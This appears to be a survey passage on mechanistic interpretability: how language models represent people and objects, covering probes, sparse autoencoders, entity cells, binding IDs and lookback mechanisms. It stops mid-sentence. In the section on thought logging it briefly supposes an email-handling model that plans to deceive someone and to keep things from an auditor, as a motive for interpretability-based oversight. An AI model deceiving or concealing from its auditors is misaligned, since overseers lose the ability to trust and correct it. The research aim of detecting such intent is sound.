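# How neural networks represent particular people and objects: what the representations refer to, and whether they can be matched across models

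## What does it mean for a network to represent a particular person or object?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve these predictions, without anyone entering facts about people or places. Whatever the model learns about Barack Obama or the Golden Gate Bridge is somewhere in those weights and the activity they produce. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal states of trained networks are and what they do. Some of this research concerns entities, which are particular people, places, objects and organisations rather than kinds or properties. An entity representation is an internal state that carries information about one entity and that the network uses as information about that entity.

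When a model reads the sentence "Obama left office in January 2017" and is asked for his birthplace, it will answer Honolulu. This raises three questions. The first is which internal state represents Obama, rather than the date or the grammar. The second is what makes that state about Obama, rather than about the word "Obama" or whoever was president at the time. The third is whether a separately trained model has the same representation. Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. For example, a researcher may find a state that reliably controls what the model outputs about Obama and still be unable to explain why it counts as being about him.

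### Tokens, layers and features

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, a design that passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each token position there is a running vector, typically of about 4,000 numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. This is the residual stream. As Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, puts it, the stream is a running sum, and no layer overwrites what came before. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer as

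hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream after the attention part adds its output. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. By the middle layers, attention may have copied information about Obama from the first word into the vector at "office", so "the state for Obama" could be in several places at once.

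Some neurons, which researchers call entity cells, seem to respond to one entity under its different names, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore mostly look for features, which are directions in the space of possible activations, rather than single neurons. If the residual stream has a large component along some direction when the text concerns Obama, and a small one otherwise, that direction is a candidate for the network's representation of Obama.

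A common way to find candidates is to train a sparse autoencoder, a two-layer network that takes in a model's activation x and tries to rebuild it as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, fᵢ(x) measures how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, so that only a few features are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations explained at least 65% of the variance. Some features were for famous people and places, including the Golden Gate Bridge.

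Some of the structure in such a list comes from the method rather than the model. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that in an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another is. If a network had one direction for US presidents and another for Obama that was active only alongside it, an optimal autoencoder would have to represent them with a different set of features. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), reconstructing the activations also gives no reliable way to separate two features that always occur together in the data. An example would be a person whose name comes up only in connection with one event.

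### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To look for a representation of Obama, one could collect sentences about him and sentences about other people, record the residual stream at some layer, and fit a direction that separates the two sets. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations carry information about whether a sentence is about Obama.

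This doesn't show that later layers use the information, which could be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have found something correlated with Obama, such as American politics around 2010. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses a case of this kind, in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of a LLaMA model. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but some fell below chance on negated versions of the same statements.

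A probe can also succeed by memorising. Researchers usually check for this with a control task, in which they train the same probe on random labels and compare the scores. The scores can be close. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a probe with 97.5% accuracy on the real task and 91.9% on the random one. A measure of the effort each task took did separate them, at 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the random one.

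To find out whether the model uses the information, one has to change the state and watch the output. Such a change is an intervention, and three kinds are common:

- **Steering** adds a direction v to the stream, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.
- **Ablation** removes something. With a probe direction w, one can subtract the part of h that lies along it, h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, and see what the model can no longer do.
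- **Activation patching** transplants a state from one run into another. One could take the state at "Obama" and put it in place of the state at "Merkel" in a text that goes on to ask for her birthplace. If the answer moves from Hamburg to Honolulu, later layers were getting the person's identity from that state.

In each case, a random change of the same size serves as a control, because almost any large enough change will alter the output.

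Yetman discusses the example of a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues then fitted a linear probe that read from the model's activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When they added a vector to the activations to flip one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the board state was present in the activations, and the model was using it to choose moves.

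Interventions can fail even when probes are accurate. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models in which probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B. In the part of BAGEL that handles understanding, intervening on a single direction or a 16-dimensional subspace had no selective effect, apparently because the information was entangled with the model's general abilities.

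An ablation that has no effect also doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information. Networks contain a good deal of redundancy, so a second pathway may do the same job. Yetman compares this to a house that is set on fire by burning grease and a lightning strike at the same time, and would have burned down from either one alone.

### Vehicle and content, sense and referent

Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for a direction inside the model and for the thing in the world that the direction tracks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content" instead. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a vector or a neuron's activity, and the content is what it represents, such as Obama. Finding where the Obama direction lies in the network locates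 the vehicle, but measuring that direction more precisely will not show whether its content is the man, the name or the office.

A further distinction about content, between referent and sense, goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1892. A name's referent is the thing in the world it is about. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same referent, Venus, so if the morning star circles the Sun, so does the evening star. But "the morning star is the evening star" is informative in a way that "the morning star is the morning star" is not. Frege explained this by saying that the two names present the planet differently. A way of presenting a referent is a sense (*Sinn* in German).

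A mention is any stretch of text that picks out an entity. The mentions "Obama", "the 44th president" and "Michelle Obama's husband" have the same referent but differ in sense. In a network, all three might produce the same state, three linked states, or three unrelated states. Experiments can investigate which of these happens.

Paperno describes an attempt, in joint work with Yingjin Song and Albert Gatt, to separate sense from referent. They asked models that take both images and text whether one object was to the left or right of another. They swapped the objects either in the picture, which changes the world but not the question, or in the question, which changes only the description. Inside the models they found a vector for an object's position and a separate direction for its role in the question, and they could steer each. Editing the position vector at the words that name the objects,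 with the picture and text unchanged, flipped the models' judgement of where the objects were up to 75–94% of the time. Paperno interprets position as a property of the referent and role as a component of the sense. The separation looks real, but position is only one property of an object, and a state can encode an object's position without being about that particular object.

### When a state counts as a representation

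In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. In that sense, every network trivially represents something. Harding (2023) gives a stricter definition in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding also explains how to test each condition.

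A successful probe shows that an activation h carries information about a property Z. Mutual information, I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h), measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. A probe that predicts Z well on new inputs guarantees that the mutual information is above some minimum.

Testing whether a model uses a property it represents requires ablating that property. The ablation should make all plausible probes for the property less certain, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information. It should also leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If ablating grammatical number changes the probabilities to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model switches to "was", the ablation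 has affected something else.

The concept of misrepresentation is meant to explain a network's mistakes. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would edit the activation until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while changing as little else as possible. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activation misrepresented the word.

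These examples concern properties of words, but the tests also apply to entities. Suppose a model is given a travel article about the harbour at Obama, a city in Japan, and starts writing about the US presidency. If moving the model's internal state towards states that the probes classify as the city corrects the output, then by Harding's test the original state misrepresented which Obama the article was about.

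Yetman keeps conditions similar to information and use but drops misrepresentation, because correct representation doesn't always lead to success, or incorrect representation to failure. A driver who stays on the highways can use a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything else, while someone who reads a perfect map upside down will reliably go the wrong way. This seems right as a point about explaining behaviour, but for entities the possibility of error is hard to do without. Someone who thinks Obama was born in Kenya has a false belief about Obama, and an account of entity representations has to allow for states that are about him but wrong.

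Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to one task at a time. This objection is somewhat persuasive for entities, because a state that represents Obama should help explain the model's answers about his birthplace, his marriage and the 2008 election.

Even when a state passes every test, the experimenter has chosen its label. Harding chooses the task and the property in advance, and acknowledges that this avoids the question of how a model's states connect to the world. In most texts, a state that tracks Barack Obama will also track his name and his role as US president from 2009 to 2017, so probes for any of these labels may do well. According to Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, many philosophical theories of content rely on the same two factors, a state's causes and its effects, and few philosophers think that either is enough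 alone. Theories of reference try to explain what would make the state refer to Obama himself rather than to his name or role.

### Entities from training and entities from the text

A model's training data mentions Obama many times. It also mentions many people named Alice, but not the particular Alice in "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", who is introduced by that sentence.

A model's weights hold what it has learned about Obama, whether or not a text mentions him. Mentioning him brings some of that information into the activations. If a text introduces an unknown person named Alice and says she is in Paris, the weights supply only what goes with the name in general, and the fact that she is in Paris exists only in the activations for that text. If the text also mentions Bob, models seem to keep the two apart with binding IDs, which are vectors that mark which attribute belongs to whom.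 Chalmers draws a similar distinction for people. Believing that Paris is the capital of France is a dispositional state, which someone has even while asleep, whereas actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent state. In a network, dispositional states would be in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations.

Many real texts mix the two. When an article reports that Obama has taken up the cello, for example, the model has to connect the new fact in its activations with what its weights already store about him.

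### Whose beliefs about whom

The referent matters in practice partly because people want to know what a model believes and what it is trying to do. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which finds out which concepts are active in a system, from propositional interpretability, which finds out the system's attitudes to whole propositions, such as what it believes, wants or supposes. In Chalmers's example, *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, which could mean that it represents an instruction to kill people or a prohibition on it. Even knowing the full proposition is not enough, because the same proposition can be a belief or a goal. Chalmers allows a thin sense of these words in which a thermostat has goals, so the project does not depend on models having minds.

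Chalmers proposes thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes, as the long-term aim. A sparse autoencoder can already list a model's active features, some of which correspond to concepts. But if a model that handles a company's email has features active for Alice, Bob and deception, the list doesn't show whether the model has concluded that Alice is deceiving Bob, has concluded that Bob is deceiving Alice, or is itself planning to deceive one of them. Whoever oversees the model would want to respond differently in each case.

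Interpreting a log entry requires knowing which people it refers to, as well as who does what to whom. If the company employs two Alices, an entry that reads "goal: keep this from Alice" is of little use until someone knows which Alice is meant. The log may also show trust in "the auditor" and distrust of "Alice" when Alice is the auditor. This is Frege's problem again, and whether the model has connected the two will affect what it does next.

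Chalmers also grants that, on the most popular theories, the content of a state depends partly on the system's environment, so a complete record of weights and activations might not be enough to determine it. One fallback is to log a description instead, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". This loses little for water but can lose more for people. If a system plans to deceive Alice, who is the auditor, the description "the auditor" will no longer fit her once she leaves the post, though the plan is still to deceive her.

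## How does a model represent an entity it knows from training?

Names and entities don't correspond one to one. "Georgia" names both a country in the Caucasus and a US state, and readers can tell which is meant only from the surrounding text. Conversely, the basketball club Saski Baskonia also goes by the name Taugrés, though the spellings are unrelated. If a model represents the entity and not just the word, its internal states should differ between the two Georgias and be similar for both names of the club.

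### Do mentions of one entity cluster together?

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested for both in five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They used about 160,000 English sentences that mention 7,877 entities, with each mention labeled by entity. For each mention, they recorded the model's state at the last token of the name. These models read from left to right, so words after a name can't affect the state at that name. The researchers therefore fed in each sentence twice and recorded the state at the name's second occurrence.

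They then averaged each entity's states to find its centre and assigned every mention to the nearest centre, which gives one cluster per entity. Purity is the share of a cluster's mentions that belong to its most common entity. Inverse purity is the share of an entity's mentions that are assigned to that entity's cluster.

Suppose the data contain ten mentions of each Georgia. Nine mentions of the country lie nearest the country's centre and one lies nearest the state's. Seven mentions of the state lie nearest the state's centre and three lie nearest the country's. The country's cluster then has 12 members, so its purity is 9/12 = 0.75, and its inverse purity is 9/10 = 0.9. For the state, purity is 7/8 ≈ 0.88 and inverse purity is 7/10 = 0.7. The F1 score combines the two as a harmonic mean:

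F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity)

This is about 0.82 for the country and 0.78 for the state. Both measures are needed because if all 20 mentions were closest to the country's centre, the country would have a perfect inverse purity of 1 but a purity of only 0.5.

Distances become misleading when vectors have thousands of dimensions, and even random vectors got nearly perfect scores. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the dimensions that best separate labelled groups. Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 0.90 in 20 dimensions, only 3% below its score with all 4,096. Because the method uses the entity labels to choose the dimensions, this shows that a small space separating the entities exists, but not that the model uses it. FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors, scored much lower after the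 same reduction.

Each model's overall score is the area under the curve of its F1 against the difficulty of the names. For ambiguous names, difficulty is the entropy of the entities a name can stand for, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of mentions that refer to entity i. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times in the data and to the river 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.2 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" is harder, at about 1.2, because its mentions are divided among the city, the university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. The models scored 0.8 to 0.9 on ambiguous names. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.38 at layer 0, where each token has the same vector in every sentence, to 0.87 at layer 8. Its hidden states for the two Georgias overlapped at layer 0 and were clearly separated by layer 8.

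For entities with several names, difficulty is the average number of single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name. The models scored 0.66 to 0.8 on these entities. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for ambiguous names, because the researchers grouped the data differently. All the models did notably worse when the difficulty was above 0.8. Saski Baskonia is one such entity, and Llama 2 7B had an F1 of 0.5 on it.

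The same model's answers about entities like this were also less consistent. Sakata and colleagues had it complete sentences such as "[X] was founded in", replacing X with each of an organisation's names in turn. On average, 71% of completions agreed with the most common one for 20 organisations whose own names were similar to each other, compared with 39% for 20 whose names were very different. Scattered representations could explain this, although the model may also have learned less about the second group.

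In a more direct test, the researchers took the model's state for a mention of an entity and patched it into the position of X in the question "Does X refer to A or B?" For a mention of San Diego, for example, the options were San Diego and San Francisco. Llama 2 13B chose correctly about 74% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the state carries the entity's identity into a new text. But success correlated only weakly (about 0.18) with how well the entity's cluster was separated.

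### Turning a state back into a name

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can write out an entity's name from its own internal state. They took the state at the last token of the name and fed it back into the same model in place of an input word, along with a trained vector that acts as an instruction to write the name. They trained one such vector per layer and did not change the model's weights.

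Most names in the researchers' data consist of two or more tokens. "Mandelbrot" can be recovered from the state at its final token, "t", only if that state contains information about all the earlier tokens. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. When the researchers repeated the procedure with random three-token sequences, the best model reproduced only 9%. They interpret the gap as evidence that models have specific mechanisms for entities. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, since they also found that a name's frequency in training text mattered more than its length.

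When the model was also given the original sentence, it reproduced 93% of names, compared with at most 19% of the random sequences. It could copy the name from the sentence, but it first had to find where the name began. Models seem to be much better at finding the boundaries of a name than at counting back three tokens.

The test counts it as a failure if a model produces "New York City" from a state recorded at "NYC", which is a drawback for anyone interested in the entity rather than the word. Another result suggests that a state's information about a name is partly separate from its information about the thing named. Averaging the states over all the tokens of a name made the name easier to recover but made facts harder to recover. A linear map fitted on 50 examples predicted a landmark's country from the state at the last token of its name, with 74% exact matches on new landmarks. Predictions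 from averaged states were less accurate.

Morand and colleagues also applied their method to every token in a sentence, a technique they call the Entity Lens. In "The City of Lights iconic landmark", the method decoded the state at "Lights" as "Paris, the City of Light" at layer 11 of the model Phi-2 and as "Paris" at layer 26. At the last layer, it decoded the state at "landmark" as "Eiffel Tower", so in this one example the method recovered something about the entity that the text doesn't state.

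### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Clustering shows that a network's states differ between entities, but it doesn't identify which part of the network's activity represents a particular entity. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of the feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also the most active feature on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

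*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most. It argues that most of the time the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves found that weaker activations were less specific and included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They point out that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. That is a reasonable defence of the label, but it leaves open whether the feature represents the bridge or measures how closely a text is related to it.

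Their autoencoders also missed many entities. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Whether an entity had a feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the data. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary of about a billion working features. The model can still represent an entity that has no feature of its own by combining more general ones. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

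### Features for known and unknown entities

A model can also represent whether it knows anything about an entity, separately from which entity it is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. To find features that indicate known entities, they scored each sparse autoencoder feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones. They reversed the subtraction to find features that indicate unknown entities. In each case, they chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four entity types.

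Each of the resulting features responds to very different entities. One is active for LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features are in the middle layers.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer nearly 100% of questions, and could make it decline even when the question was about a famous player. Steering with the known-entity feature made it invent facts about the nonexistent Wilson Brown. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that nothing in the model could write to the unknown-entity direction. The direction seems to work by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name, which they normally do to retrieve facts about the entity.

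In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a probe could tell real entities from made-up ones before the model had generated any answer, with an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 for telling well-known entities from real but obscure ones. This signal was spread over many attention heads, and only one or two heads ranked in the top 20 for all four types of entity.

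Other results depend on the method of measurement. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) distinguishes real from fake entities in six ways, including from a single neuron, a single attention head, a single autoencoder feature and the length of the name's input vector. That length is available before the model has computed anything, so part of what looks like recognition may only reflect how common the tokens are. None of the six measurements shows that the model uses the signal.

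A model can also recognise an entity and still answer incorrectly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. On one account from 2025, a model declines to answer by default, and features for recognised entities suppress this refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks the direction for refusing into a set of features for hedging, politeness and apology. Only one of these features writes the opening token that carries the causal effect, and the paper found no feature that marked invented answers.

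### Entity cells

Neuroscientists have long debated whether a brain could have a "grandmother cell", a single neuron for a single person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for the equivalent in seven language models, using 200 popular entities. For each entity they ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They normalised each activation a as z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts. A neuron's stability score for an entity is

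S = mean(z)² / standard deviation(z)

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell. Suppose one neuron has normalised activations of 8, 9 and 10 on three prompts about Obama, while another has 2, 15 and 10. Both average 9, so the numerator of the score is 81 for both. The first varies less, with a standard deviation of about 0.82, and scores about 99. The second has a standard deviation of about 5.35 and scores about 15.

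In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the top-scoring cells were in layers 0 to 5. The only two exceptions were for *Power* and *Saw*. Nothing in the method favours early layers, so this pattern comes from the model.

A high score doesn't show that a neuron is specific to one entity, because the score doesn't compare entities with each other. The score can also be unstable when there are few prompts, and Yona and colleagues report using only two per entity. A neuron with activations of 3.00 and 3.02 on those two prompts would score about 900, far more than the steady neuron in the example. The case for entity cells therefore depends on the interventions.

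The ablation test multiplies a cell's activation by a number α, which is lowered from 1 to −3. For the Obama cell (neuron 10,941 in layer 2), the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 at α = −3, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed the test, meaning that suppressing the cell substantially reduced recall for its entity without disrupting the model in general. Setting α to 0 would remove the cell's output, but setting it to −3 reverses that output and triples its strength, which might also cancel information about Obama from other neurons.

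For the injection test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the state at X to an average over entities and then activated a single cell. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, activating the right entity's cell succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did using the average state alone. The researchers chose the injection strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the results compared with a fixed strength, but the difference from the controls is still very large. Using the top five cells instead of one helped with only one more entity.

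The researchers mostly found the same neurons when they varied the names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to more than one particular string.

In the full list of cells, some entries share a top cell, including Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so these cells may be responding to the word. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. The list also has only one Georgia, and a prompt like "The origin of Georgia" doesn't show which Georgia is meant. The experiments test several names for one entity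 much more thoroughly than one name shared by several entities.

The causal results were weaker in most of the other six models. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the same model with further training, which kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. There, 123 cells passed the ablation test. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, the candidate cells were again mostly in early layers, but only 42 entities were left after the checks for the injection test. Its Obama cell is neuron 2,883 in layer 0, so a neuron's position in one model is no guide to finding the same entity in another. The remaining models come from other families:

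| Model | Cells passing the ablation test, of 200 | Of these, passing the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Injection succeeds as often in OLMo as in Qwen2.5, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also affected recall for the control entity. In these four models, a different form of a name led to exactly the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time.

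### The same entity in different languages

The Golden Gate Bridge feature and the Paris cell suggest that a model can have one representation of an entity for several languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, using 12 models, 17 languages and 2,619 facts. They measured how well a model connects an entity's names by asking it to translate them, such as from the Japanese name for the United Kingdom to the English one. They then checked whether the model could recall the same fact in both languages.

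Across pairs of languages, translating the subject of a fact correlated with recalling the fact consistently, at above 0.7 in every model. When a model couldn't translate either the subject or the answer in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. But translating the names did not guarantee consistent recall. Gemma 3 12B got at least one of the four translations right in over 99% of cases, but recalled the fact consistently in only 64%.

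A model that is generally good at a language will be better at both tasks, which could by itself produce a correlation. Liu and colleagues also added the subject's English name in brackets after the original name, leaving the rest of the question in its own language. This raised average accuracy from 0.43 to 0.56 in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English text, but only from 0.73 to 0.76 in the more multilingual Gemma 3 12B. So OLMo had often learned the fact but failed to retrieve it from the non-English name. They also examined the most likely output words at each layer, and found that adding the English name made the correct answer rank higher in several languages at once.

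This is only indirect evidence about entity representations, because a model could translate a name correctly by linking two separate states. But it suggests that whatever connects a model's names for an entity works less well for some languages than for others.

### One neuron or many?

These findings fit two accounts of how a model represents an entity. In the localised account, each entity has its own component, such as a single neuron. In the distributed account, an entity corresponds to a pattern across many components, each of which also helps to represent other entities. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is localised in that it is one direction, but distributed in that the direction involves many neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their features with all the neurons in earlier layers, and for 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

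The clustering results favour the distributed picture, at least for the layers where the clustering is strongest. A 20-dimensional space can't give each of 7,877 entities its own dimension, so each entity has to be represented by a region, defined by a combination of values on dimensions that all the entities share.

Both pictures could be right, each about a different stage of processing. Yona and colleagues suggest that entity cells direct the model towards a state for the entity, which gives it access to facts stored across many other components. A cell would then be more like the label on a mental file than the file itself. The cells could plausibly act first, since they are mostly in layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B, while the clusters in Llama 2 7B are clearest at layers 6 to 8.

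But a model doesn't seem to need entity cells to tell entities apart. Llama 3 and Mistral separate entities about as well as the other models of their size that Sakata and colleagues tested, yet in close relatives or versions of these models, only 5 of 200 entities had a cell that passed both of Yona's tests. Distributed representation is therefore the better general account for now. Entity cells are real but a special case, and they are clearest in one version of Qwen.

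A different measure could still change this. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to English or Chinese in 17 models. Suppressing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but suppressing the English neurons hurt English more than Chinese in only five. The measure of a neuron's importance affected how cleanly the languages separated, and even in which direction. The search for entity cells used a single score that ranks neurons one at a time, so it could have missed entities that a small group of neurons represents together. A useful experiment would be to activate the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B and check whether the state a few layers later moves into the cluster for Obama.

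## How does a model keep track of entities introduced in a text?

To answer "Where is Bob?" after reading "Alice is in Paris, Bob is in Tokyo", a model must record in its activations that Alice goes with Paris and Bob with Tokyo. Recording only which people and cities the text mentions isn't enough, because "Alice is in Tokyo, Bob is in Paris" mentions the same ones. Psychologists call the problem of keeping track of such pairings the binding problem. It also arises in vision, where someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to match each colour to the right shape.

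### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model attaches matching tags, which they called binding IDs, to the two members of each pair. In their main task, a text says that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. On their hypothesis, the state at the k-th name and the state at the k-th country are each a sum of two vectors:

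state at name e = f(e) + b(k)

state at country a = g(a) + c(k)

The vector f(e) identifies the person, and g(a) identifies the country. The vectors b(k) and c(k) carry the binding ID and depend only on k. When the question names Bob, the model retrieves the country whose binding ID matches Bob's, which is Thailand.

Binding IDs never occur on their own in the activations, but researchers can estimate the difference between two of them. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The countries' identities average out, leaving c(2) − c(1). They then added this difference to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand" to swap the two countries' IDs. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob.

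In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the IDs of the two names instead had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Two changes that only damaged the model would be unlikely to cancel out, so this is strong evidence that the model matches IDs. Using random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

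The IDs also work across tasks. With three pairs in each text, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the ID differences in the capitals task with ones they had estimated from texts about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% for the task's own IDs and 31%, about chance, for random vectors. The vector that marks Alice in one text can therefore mark a square in another. A binding ID represents Alice only in combination with the information about her name, and only within one text.

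The interventions worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that relies on a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

### From the question to the answer

Binding IDs explain how a model could store the pairs, but they explain little about how it retrieves them. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the retrieval through the layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories about two characters. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must answer what Carla believes the cup contains.

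Researchers found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of some identifying information. It stores one copy, the address, next to information that may be useful later, the payload. It places the other copy, the pointer, at the token where it has to produce an answer. Attention compares vectors at different positions, so it can match the pointer to the address and copy the payload to the pointer's position.

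In these stories, the identifying information consists of ordering IDs, which mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. The steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at "Bob" and "jar" carry the IDs for first character and first object. Those at "Carla" and "cup" carry the IDs for second character and second object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these IDs are present at the drinks. The state at "coffee" holds the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink".
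3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so pointers with their IDs move to the last token of the prompt. They match the address at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink".
4. "Second drink" then serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, it matches the token for the second drink, and the model retrieves the word "coffee".

Addresses are useful because the model processes the story before the question. They let the model leave information where it is until that information is needed.

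A patching experiment supports the last step. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer is tea, the first drink. They patched the state at the last token of this story into the run on the original one. When they patched it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, so the state already contained the word. When they patched it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage, the state apparently contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer.

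If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, another lookback brings information about Carla to the question about Bob. The researchers are less sure what this lookback's payload contains. They tested only stories for which the model had answered the question correctly, so their account does not explain how tracking fails.

### Order of mention and names

The question names Carla, but the ordering ID identifies her as the second character. Identifying characters by their order works in a story with two characters but is less reliable in a long list. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two other ways that models find the answer.

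They separated the routes by patching the state at the last token from one list into another. In the original list, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The patched model's answer depends on what the state contains:

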